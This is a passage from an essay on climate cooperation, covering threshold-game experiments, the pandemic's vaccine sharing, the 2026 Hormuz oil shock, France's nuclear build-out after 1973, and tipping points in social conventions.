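For the group, avoiding the catastrophe is worthwhile at a much lower loss. If the countries ignore the catastrophe, their best plan is for each to cut 20 units and gain 200. To avoid it, each must cut 30 units and gain 150, which is better for the group if the catastrophe would cause each country to lose more than 50. When the loss is between 50 and 420.5, all 20 countries would prefer to avoid the catastrophe but each would defect, so they again face a prisoner's dilemma. Barrett finds that no self-enforcing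 agreement can avoid the catastrophe in that range. The range exists because a country ignores how much its cuts slow gradual warming for the other 19. If the only benefit of cuts were preventing the catastrophe, both figures would be 450.

### Six players and a joint target

Milinski and colleagues (2008) ran an early experiment of this kind, described in *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change*. Students played in groups of six without talking. Each started with €40 and paid €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account in each of ten rounds. If the account reached €120, everyone kept the rest of their money. If it fell short, they risked losing everything they had left.

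| Risk of loss if the group falls short | Average payoff if each pays €20 | Average payoff if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

Only the first row is clear evidence of a failure to cooperate. At a 50 per cent risk, players gained nothing on average by reaching the target, and at 10 per cent they were better off ignoring it.

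Barrett attributes the five failures at 90 per cent mainly to the ban on communication. If the players could sign a treaty, he argues, none would want to leave it. If one did, the other five would pay €84 between them, just enough to make the outsider willing to pay the last €36, which would leave it with €4 instead of the €20 it would have kept as a member. This reasoning assumes that the five members can commit first and that the outsider believes them.

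### What happens when nobody knows where the danger begins

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, let players exchange proposals and pledges before deciding what to pay. They put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought gave each of the ten players €0.05. Each player lost €15 unless the group bought enough chips.

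When players knew that the group needed 150 chips, eight of ten groups avoided the loss. In each of the other two, a single player bought far fewer chips than promised. All ten groups succeeded when the threshold was known but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. When the loss was known but the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, only one group bought more than 100, and it had a 7 per cent chance of avoiding the loss. Groups in that version bought 77 chips on average, about half as many as when they knew the threshold.

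The five-country example shows why these two kinds of uncertainty have such different effects. Suppose the number of contributions needed to avert the loss of 10 is equally likely to be any number from one to five. Each contribution then lowers the chance of disaster by a fifth, which is worth 2 to every country. With the usual benefit of 2, a contributor gets back 4 of the 5 it spends.

| Other countries that contribute | Gain from contributing if all five are needed | Gain from contributing if the number needed is unknown |
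|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | −3 | −1 |
| 4 | 7 | −1 |

As with the funding of fusion research, uncertainty about the threshold means that each additional contribution only gradually lowers the chance of disaster. Staying out is again each country's best choice, although each loses 10 if all stay out and gains 5 if all contribute. The loss would have to exceed 15, rather than 3, for a country to be better off contributing. Uncertainty about the size of the loss does much less harm, because a country that would trigger a disaster by dropping out still has good reason to contribute, provided the average loss is large enough.

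In Barrett's 20-country example, if the threshold could be anywhere from 590 to 610 units, each country must stand to lose at least 590 from the catastrophe, rather than 420.5, to be deterred from defecting. If the threshold could be anywhere from 500 to 700, the minimum loss rises to 6,800. Barrett's table gives 8,703 for the narrower range, but that seems to be the result of mistakenly multiplying by the number of countries, since his formula for each country's best choice gives 590. His conclusion that uncertainty about the threshold is very damaging doesn't depend on the higher number.

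The same reasoning predicts when cooperation will collapse in the laboratory. A €1 chip gives its buyer €0.05 directly, so it pays for itself only if it also lowers the buyer's expected loss by at least €0.95. With €15 at stake, this requires a range of possible thresholds no wider than 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested ranges both narrower and wider than this.

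| Chips needed | What a €1 chip is worth to its buyer | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 for the last chip needed | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation collapsed as the range widened from 10 chips to 20, or from about 7 to 13 per cent of the average threshold. The six groups in the second row that weren't certain to be safe still had at least a 30 per cent chance of being safe. The success rates in the first and last rows match those from 2012 exactly, which suggests that they come from the same groups. If so, the new evidence comes from 30 groups rather than 50.

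Even with the widest range, many players still bought the ten cheap chips, which cost them little and helped everyone. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports that earlier research also found that people contribute more with an uncertain threshold than with none.

### Longer games and early warnings

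Hurlstone and colleagues tested whether better information could help groups reach a target they were initially uncertain about. They recruited 240 people at the University of Western Australia to play a ten-round game in groups of six. Players started with $40 each and lost 90 per cent of their remaining money if their group missed its target. After five rounds, some groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range of possible targets.

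| What players knew about the target | Average group contribution | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|
| $120 | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| $0 to $240, then $84 to $156 | $109 | 38% |
| $0 to $240, then $108 to $132 | $124 | 61% |

The precise warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. The chance of avoiding the loss also rose, from 42 to 61 per cent, but with only ten groups in each version, that could be luck. A group could have guaranteed its safety by contributing $132, only $2 more per player than $120, but just two of the ten groups with the precise warning contributed that much.

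Uncertainty seems to have done less harm here than in the one-round games. Hurlstone and colleagues calculate that a group facing a target between $0 and $240 would maximise its expected earnings by contributing about $107, which gives it a 44 per cent chance of avoiding the loss. The groups averaged $101, whereas purely self-interested players would have contributed about $11. So most of the failures came from a target that might have been too expensive to meet, not from free riding.

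*Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, by Hurlstone, White and Newell, reports a larger experiment on what happens if a warning reveals that the danger is closer than people thought. It recruited 750 adults online and put them in groups of five. Some groups began with a target between 50 and 150 tokens and learned halfway through that it was between 145 and 155. All of these groups reached 100 tokens, compared with 80 per cent of groups that got no warning, but only 36 per cent reached 150. Among groups that had known from the start that the target was between 100 and 200, 28 per cent reached 150, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

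Groups that knew the target sometimes still missed it when it was high. All 25 groups reached a known target of 100 tokens, but only 64 per cent reached a known target of 150. A player who paid an equal share of the higher target, 30 of their 40 tokens, kept 10 if the group succeeded and 1 if it failed. A player who paid nothing kept 4 if the group failed. If players had to decide at the same time, paying an equal share would make sense only if the chance that the others would pay theirs was at least one in three for the higher target, or one in nine for the lower.

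### Unequal wealth and private protection

In *Inequality, Communication, and the Avoidance of Disastrous Climate Change in a Public Goods Game*, Tavoni and colleagues (2011) made three players in each group of six pay the maximum for the first three rounds while the other three paid nothing. After that, everyone chose how much to pay. Only two of ten groups reached the target when players couldn't make pledges, compared with six of ten when they could. Hurlstone and colleagues explain that pledges let the richer players signal that they would make up the difference, and the poorer players were willing to trust them.

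Rich players may be less generous if they can protect themselves. *The private solution trap in collective action problems across 34 nations* (Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 7,504 students in groups of four. Two players in each group had 120 units of money and two had 80. A group could protect everyone for 160 units, or a player could protect one person for 60. Anyone left unprotected lost everything.

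About 61 per cent of groups paid for the shared protection. In four-fifths of those, at least one player had also bought private protection, so some of the money was wasted. On average, a group ended up with 86 of a possible 240 units. Rich players bought private protection about twice as often as poor players. They put 31 per cent of their wealth towards the shared protection, while poor players put in 40 per cent and were more likely to end up with no protection at all.

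The rich players' choice is understandable. A rich player who pays 40, an equal share of the public cost, keeps 80 if the group succeeds and nothing if it fails. With private protection, the same player is certain to keep 60, so relying on the group is worthwhile on average only if its chance of success is at least three in four. For a poor player, an even chance is enough. Rich countries face a similar choice between cutting emissions and building sea walls, although sea walls can't protect a country from every possible effect of climate change.

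### How far students stand for governments

The pattern doesn't seem to depend on using students. Malthouse and colleagues cite evidence that students behave much like broader samples in comparable games, and the adults in the online experiment were 40 on average. It is less clear whether governments behave like individuals.

The experiments probably make cooperation look easier than it is. Players know the exact payoffs, have no coal industry to protect, and suffer any loss within the hour. Barrett cites an estimate that losing the Greenland ice sheet would raise sea level by 2 to 7 metres, but over a period of 300 to more than 1,000 years. A government that gives little weight to people living then has little reason to avoid crossing that threshold, even if it knows exactly where it is.

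Other features, though, make cooperation easier. Governments talk to one another for years, can sign treaties and can punish one another through trade. Also, only some countries are important players. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* describes a threshold that the world can avoid crossing only if some large emitters, such as China and the United States, cut their emissions. Each of them then has a reason to act if it expects enough others to. A small country can't make the same difference and could still free ride.

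Barrett and Dannenberg see a parallel between their experiment and the climate talks. With an uncertain threshold, players proposed a target that was too low, pledged less than the target required and then contributed less than they had pledged. Governments have also pledged too little to meet their shared temperature goal, although their pledges, unlike the players', barely exceed what they already plan to do. We can learn little about real negotiations from the success rates themselves, because the experimenters chose the costs and losses, but we can learn more from the difference between groups that knew the threshold and groups that didn't.

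### What scientists know about real thresholds

*Exceeding 1.5°C Global Warming Could Trigger Multiple Climate Tipping Points* (Armstrong McKay et al., 2022) estimates that the Greenland ice sheet would begin an irreversible collapse at between 0.8 and 3°C of warming, with a best estimate of 1.5°C. Its range for the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water towards Europe, is 1.4 to 8°C.

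The world has warmed by about 1.4°C, and each trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide adds roughly 0.45°C. Warming through the rest of the Greenland range would therefore take about 3.6 trillion tonnes, which is more than 80 years of emissions at the 2026 rate. One year's cuts by a single country would barely change the chance of crossing the threshold.

Part of the difficulty is that governments control only their emissions. To turn a temperature threshold into a limit on emissions, scientists also have to estimate how much carbon dioxide will stay in the air and how much warming it will cause. Both estimates are uncertain.

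Early warning signs might narrow the range. Some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a threshold, so scientists look for this slowing in past measurements. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a Forthcoming Collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation*, used such signs to predict a collapse between 2025 and 2095. Ben-Yami and colleagues (2024) showed in *Uncertainties Too Large to Predict Tipping Times of Major Earth System Components from Historical Data* how much such predictions depend on the data and assumptions. Their estimates for the Atlantic circulation ran from 2050 to 8065.

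Even an accurate warning may come too late, because the signs become clearest near the threshold, when countries would have to cut emissions very fast to avoid it. Barrett points out that cutting this fast costs more, so only a huge loss would deter countries from defecting.

Barrett jokes that a machine programmed to cause a catastrophe at a stated concentration of greenhouse gases would solve the collective action problem. He and Dannenberg actually recommend penalties that governments control, such as the ozone treaty's trade ban. A treaty can specify exactly what a country will lose by staying out, and when.

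## The pandemic and the 2026 oil shock

A danger threshold helps only if governments act before the loss happens. A pandemic or an oil crisis, by contrast, changes what people do within weeks in many countries at once. COVID-19 and the war with Iran that began in February 2026 both sharply cut the world's oil use, though neither cut came from an agreement to protect the climate. The effect on the climate depends on how much of the change lasts after the emergency.

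### When a temporary shock can have a lasting effect

Suppose a crisis lowers the cost of contributing in the five-country example from 5 to 1 for one year, perhaps by making fossil fuels expensive. With b = 2, all five countries contribute that year. When the cost returns to 5, each country gains 3 by stopping, so they all stop. At that cost, the only equilibrium is for no country to contribute, regardless of what they did the year before.

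The result changes if countries that stay out get nothing from the others' contributions. All five may be stuck outside before the crisis, because a country that joined alone would lose 3. The crisis brings them in, and they stay once the cost is back at 5, because each gets 5 by staying and 0 by leaving. The shock has moved them to a better equilibrium that already existed before the crisis.

Even in the dilemma, a shock can have a lasting effect through what people buy or build during it. A country that installs solar panels during a crisis has paid most of their cost in advance, so it will keep using them when fuel is cheap again. It may not replace them when they wear out, though. A law passed during the crisis can also stay in force afterward, until a later government repeals it.

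A shock can also change expectations. For example, an electric car might cost $8,000 more than a petrol car and save $500 on fuel in an ordinary year and $1,000 in a crisis year. Over 15 ordinary years it would save $7,500, slightly less than the extra cost. But a buyer who has just lived through a crisis and now expects one year in five to be a crisis year would count on saving $9,000, and so would buy the electric car even after petrol prices have fallen.

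### Emissions during the pandemic

In early April 2020, when governments had told much of the world to stay at home, daily carbon dioxide emissions were about 17 per cent below their 2019 average. Fossil emissions fell by a little over 5 per cent over the whole year, or about 2 billion tonnes, the largest annual drop on record. By December, emissions were higher than a year earlier, and in 2021 they returned to roughly their 2019 level.

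The rebound was to be expected in a collective action problem. Lockdowns reduced travel, but people still had the same cars, boilers and power plants afterwards, and no new reason to avoid using them. Air travel recovered more slowly but passed its 2019 level in 2024.

Government spending had more lasting effects than lockdowns did. The European Union borrowed jointly on a large scale for the first time and required members to put at least 37 per cent of its main recovery fund towards climate goals. Several countries also raised their subsidies for electric cars, and European sales of these cars more than doubled in 2020 while total car sales fell. But stricter EU emissions limits for new cars took effect the same year, so the subsidies explain only part of the rise.

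### A shared threat and a shared invention

Caparrós and Finus (2020), in *The Corona-Pandemic*, argued that controlling the virus was a weakest-link public good, because an outbreak anywhere put every other country at risk. Smallpox eradication had the same structure and succeeded, but they warned against assuming that countries would reach the good equilibrium again.

They pointed to a laboratory game in which each player picks a number from 1 to 7 and earns 60, plus 20 times the lowest number anyone picks, minus 10 times their own. If everyone picks 7, each earns 130. If everyone picks 1, each earns 70. Both outcomes are equilibria, but a player who picks 7 earns only 10 if anyone else picks 1. If the others will pick either 7 or 1, choosing 7 makes sense only when there is at least an even chance that all of them will pick 7. With seven other players acting independently, each must be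 at least about 91 per cent likely to pick 7. When groups repeated the game in experiments, the lowest number soon fell close to 1.

Players did much better when they could exclude others from the group, and governments tried something similar by banning travel. But Caparrós and Finus doubted that travel bans could work for long in a connected world. Countries also wanted different levels of pandemic control, so the more ambitious ones might have to pay the least ambitious to do more.

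Cooperation began badly in early 2020, when many governments restricted exports of masks and medical equipment and some EU members blocked sales to one another.

Regulators approved the first widely used Covid-19 vaccines in December 2020, less than a year after Chinese scientists had published the virus's genome. By that December, the United States alone had committed more than $10 billion to vaccines. It had good reason to pay without waiting for other countries, because reopening its economy even a few weeks sooner was worth far more than that.

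Everyone could share the knowledge of how to make a vaccine, but a dose used in Canada could not also be used in Kenya, and factories could not make enough for everyone in early 2021. By November 2020, rich countries with about a seventh of the world's people had reserved roughly half of the doses manufacturers had agreed to sell. Canada ordered about ten doses per person.

Some of this over-ordering was insurance against vaccines failing. If each of five candidate vaccines has an even chance of working, a country that orders enough of all five has a 97 per cent chance of getting at least one that works. If all five work, it ends up with five times what it needs. Countries could have had the same protection more cheaply by buying together and sharing whatever worked.

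COVAX, a shared-purchase scheme set up in 2020 by WHO and two vaccine organisations, Gavi and CEPI, aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, enough to vaccinate the most vulnerable 20 per cent of people in participating countries. Most rich countries joined or gave money, but they also signed their own contracts, which gave them earlier access to doses. Each country gained by doing this whatever the others did, so pooling purchases had its own free rider problem.

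COVAX also relied heavily on one Indian manufacturer. India stopped most vaccine exports in spring 2021, when its own cases surged, and did not resume deliveries to COVAX until November. The EU began requiring export permits in January 2021, and Italy used the rule in March to block 250,000 doses bound for Australia. The EU still exported far more vaccine than the United States did in those months.

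COVAX had delivered a little over 900 million doses by the end of 2021, less than half its target. About three-quarters of people in rich countries had received at least one dose by then, compared with fewer than one in ten in the poorest. Many of the doses sent to poorer countries were donations close to their expiry date, and those countries turned down more than 100 million of them in December alone. COVAX reached nearly 2 billion doses only when it closed at the end of 2023, long after supply had overtaken demand.

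The weakest-link incentive to share vaccines turned out to be small. A rich country that vaccinated its own people could reopen while the virus spread elsewhere, and since nobody expected to eradicate the disease, no country could expect the savings that made smallpox eradication such a good investment. A shared threat and an effective vaccine were enough to get governments to pay for research and vaccinate their own citizens, but not enough to get them to share vaccines with other countries.

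The record also counts against Rosenberg's expectation that other countries would soon seize a valuable invention. India and South Africa asked the World Trade Organization in October 2020 to suspend patents on COVID-19 products. Governments agreed to a narrow version for vaccines 20 months later, when doses were no longer scarce. Clean energy has one advantage over vaccines. Factories already make more solar panels than buyers want, so one country's purchases don't leave others without.

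In May 2025 WHO's members adopted a pandemic agreement under which participating manufacturers would make 20 per cent of their production of vaccines and medicines available to WHO in an emergency. It left the details to a later annex. Such a law could be the pandemic's most useful legacy, but governments will have to comply with it even when they are frightened.

### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz

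Before the war, about 20 million barrels of oil a day passed through the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf. From March to May 2026 the average was 2.7 million, according to the IEA's *How global oil supplies have readjusted to help fill the huge gap* (2026). The price of North Sea oil reached a record $144 a barrel in April, more than double its pre-war level.

Burning a barrel of oil releases about 0.43 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a rise of $72 a barrel costs users as much as a carbon tax of nearly $170 a tonne. No climate treaty has come close to imposing a price that high on the whole world. Governments would have collected the revenue from a tax, but much of the extra money spent on oil went to producers outside the Gulf. American exports of crude oil and fuel reached a record 13.1 million barrels a day in May, and Kazakhstan, Brazil and Venezuela increased production.

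Oil importers cooperated quite well. Within two weeks, the IEA's members unanimously agreed to release 400 million barrels from emergency stocks, the largest release in the agency's history and equal to about 23 days of the oil that had stopped passing through the strait. Lower prices benefited every importer, whether or not it had released any oil. China, which isn't a full member, helped even more by cutting its crude imports by 4.6 million barrels a day between February and May. It could do so because it had large stocks and needed less oil, which also gave it little reason to care whether other importers were free riding.

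The United States and Iran reached a deal in June to reopen the strait, but the disruption continued. Gulf exports had recovered to more than 80 per cent of their pre-war level by November, and oil cost about $95 a barrel on 2 December, after several tankers struck mines (Pan, 2026, *Oil extends rally as attacks on Gulf shipping mount*).

The Global Carbon Project projects that oil emissions will fall by 1.9 per cent in 2026, or about 230 million tonnes, roughly a ninth of the drop in 2020. Oil emissions are falling in every major region, and by 4.6 per cent in China, according to Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026).

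### Saving fuel and replacing it

Much of the fall in oil demand will probably not last. At the start of 2026, the IEA expected demand to rise by 930,000 barrels a day that year. By September it expected a fall of 2.5 million, or 2.4 per cent (Evans, *Global fossil-fuel emissions set to fall in 2026 amid Hormuz crisis*, 2026). In June, when the IEA still expected a fall of only 1.1 million, it forecast a rise of 2 million in 2027 as trade recovered and prices eased (IEA, *Oil Market Report*, 2026). On that forecast, demand in 2027 would have been 900,000 barrels a day higher than before the war.

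Electric car sales are the best evidence of a more durable change. They fell in the first quarter of 2026 but were 35 per cent higher in the second, with records in 50 countries, according to the IEA's *Quarterly sales of electric cars break records in several key markets* (2026). In Australia, Brazil, India, South Korea and Vietnam, sales between March and June were about double those of a year earlier. Argus Media (2026) reports that Australian petrol prices rose around 34 per cent and that electric car sales in April nearly tripled.

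The effect on the world total is much smaller. The IEA now expects electric cars to make up 29 per cent of sales in 2026, one percentage point more than it forecast in May, though the May forecast may already have included some of the crisis's effect. Sales in China will stagnate because its whole car market is weak.

One percentage point of world sales is less than a million cars. A million electric cars that each replace 1,000 litres of petrol a year save about 17,000 barrels a day, a tiny part of the fall in demand expected for 2026. So most of that fall must have come from people driving, flying and producing less, and from electric vehicles bought before the war. But the new cars will keep saving oil for about 15 years, and they may lead companies to build more chargers.

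China's figures separate the two effects fairly well. Myllyvirta (2026), in *China's CO2 emissions fall in Q2 2026*, found that the country used 9 per cent less oil in the second quarter than a year earlier, and 16 per cent less for transport. Before the war, the oil company Sinopec had forecast that diesel use would fall by 6 per cent and petrol use by 5 per cent in 2026, according to Carbon Brief's version of the analysis. Actual sales fell by 9 per cent in the first half, so more than half of that decline would probably have happened without the war. A Chinese state oil company's think tank now suggests that the country's oil demand may already have peaked, Pan reports.

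Carbon Brief's *'Science under attack' at UN talks* reports that electric car registrations rose by 34 per cent across 17 EU countries in the year to May, but that some executives expected interest to weaken if petrol became cheaper. Governments that shelter drivers from high prices, even for good reasons, also reduce the incentive to switch.

Some countries replaced expensive gas with coal. The IEA had expected coal demand to fall slightly in 2026 and now expects it to rise by 1.2 per cent. Evans attributes much of the rise to other causes, including the El Niño weather pattern, which increased the need for cooling and left less water for hydropower. Few countries can switch from gas to coal on a large scale. Climate TRACE (2026), which tracks emissions worldwide, found that power-sector emissions fell in the first half of the year, so there was no general return to coal. It also found that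 road transport emissions rose, which is hard to reconcile with the IEA's figures for oil.

The war's effect on solar panels is harder to isolate because installations were already at a record level. More years of data are available for the gas crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. EU countries burned more coal for electricity that year, but they also installed almost 50% more solar capacity than in 2021. In 2023 their coal power fell by about a quarter. The extra coal power had come from existing plants, which owners could soon turn down again, while the new solar panels stayed in place.

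The IEA's director, Fatih Birol, says the Hormuz crisis is "turbocharging" electrification, but his agency's projections are more cautious. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, an article on the latest *World Energy Outlook*, reports that the main scenarios have changed little since 2025 and that the world is still heading for at least 2.4°C of warming. In a separate case, oil and gas decline faster if governments respond more strongly, so the outcome still depends heavily on what they do after prices fall.

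### France after 1973

The oil crisis of 1973 shows how a country can make such a response last. Arab producers cut exports, and the price of oil roughly quadrupled within months. At the time, France got about 40 per cent of its electricity from oil. In March 1974 its prime minister, Pierre Messmer, announced a plan to order 13 large nuclear reactors within two years, and many more followed. Nuclear power grew from about 8 per cent of French electricity in 1973 to around three-quarters in 1990. France's carbon dioxide emissions fell by roughly a quarter between the late 1970s and the late 1980s.

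Oil prices collapsed in 1986, but by then France had built most of the reactors, and they were cheap to run. A state-owned utility had ordered them in series to a few standard designs, so the programme didn't depend on private investors' guesses about the price of oil. A second oil shock in 1979 also helped keep the programme going.

France did not need any other country to follow, because French consumers got most of the benefit of importing less oil. The shock gave other countries a reason to use less oil too, but it didn't give them a common way to do it. Danish power companies switched from oil to coal, which was worse for the climate. The United States lowered its national speed limit to 55 miles an hour, which saved some fuel until Congress repealed the limit in 1995.

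A government that wants to copy France today has easier options, since a solar farm takes a year or two to build once it has permission and a grid connection. The 1973 shock also led oil-importing countries to found the IEA in 1974 and agree to hold emergency stocks, which is why they had oil to release in 2026.

### How many people it takes to overturn a convention

A shock might also change what people expect of one another, and some researchers hope that a committed minority could then change everyone's behaviour. *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) measured how large such a minority has to be in a simple case.

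The researchers recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, two randomly chosen members of a group saw a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. The pair earned money if the names matched and lost money if not. Players saw only their own and their partner's choices, yet every group soon settled on a single name. The researchers then added confederates who always used a different one.

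| Confederates as a share of the group | What happened to the new name |
|---|---|
| Less than 25% | On average, 6% of the other players were using it at the end |
| 25–27% | It spread to between 72% and 100% |
| 31% | Everyone adopted it |

In the five groups with smaller minorities, the few converts eventually went back to the old name. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

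A minority far short of half can win because people judge from a limited number of encounters. In the researchers' model, a player remembers about 12 meetings and uses whichever name was more common in them. If a quarter of the group always uses the new name and everyone else uses the old one, the new name will by chance be in the majority in a player's remembered meetings about 1.4 per cent of the time. With a minority of 15 per cent, that falls to about 0.07 per cent. Each convert makes the next conversion more likely, but if conversions are too rare, people drift back before enough of them have switched.

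Centola and colleagues stress that 25 per cent isn't a universal threshold. Their model gives a higher threshold if people have longer memories or are attached to the old convention. Iacopini, Petri and colleagues note in *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (2022) that minorities of very different sizes, some extremely small, have tipped groups in other studies.

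### Norms when contributing stays costly

All these players were in a pure coordination game. Nobody had a stake in which name won, and once most people used the new one, anyone who kept using the old one lost money. In the five-country dilemma, a committed minority doesn't give the others a reason to join. If two countries contribute no matter what the rest do, each of the others gets 4 by free riding and 1 by contributing too.

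A norm can change this if breaking it is unpleasant enough. Suppose a country that stays out loses a fixed amount of reputation or goodwill for every country that contributes. If the amount is 0.5, it loses only 2 when all four others contribute, and it still does better by staying out. At 1.5, it does better by joining once three others have. Three committed countries could then bring in the other two, but three is 60 per cent of the group rather than 25 per cent. Canada's departure from Kyoto suggests that governments can tolerate considerable disapproval.

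Norms may matter more within countries, where they affect which laws voters accept. *Earth stewardship* argues that norms and incentives both have to change, and that a change in either can prompt a change in the other. One of its examples is the abolition of slavery in Britain. Twelve men began a campaign in 1787, and boycotts and public education gradually made slavery unacceptable to much of the public. Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807 and slavery itself in 1833. But incentives had changed too, because Europe was developing a sugar-beet industry and the government compensated slave-owners. Brazil became the last country to abolish slavery 55 years later.

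The article also cites an estimate that carbon taxes could be about 40 per cent lower if people who made one low-carbon choice went on to make others and influenced their friends. A tax of $100 a tonne could fall to $60, for example, but governments would still have to impose it.
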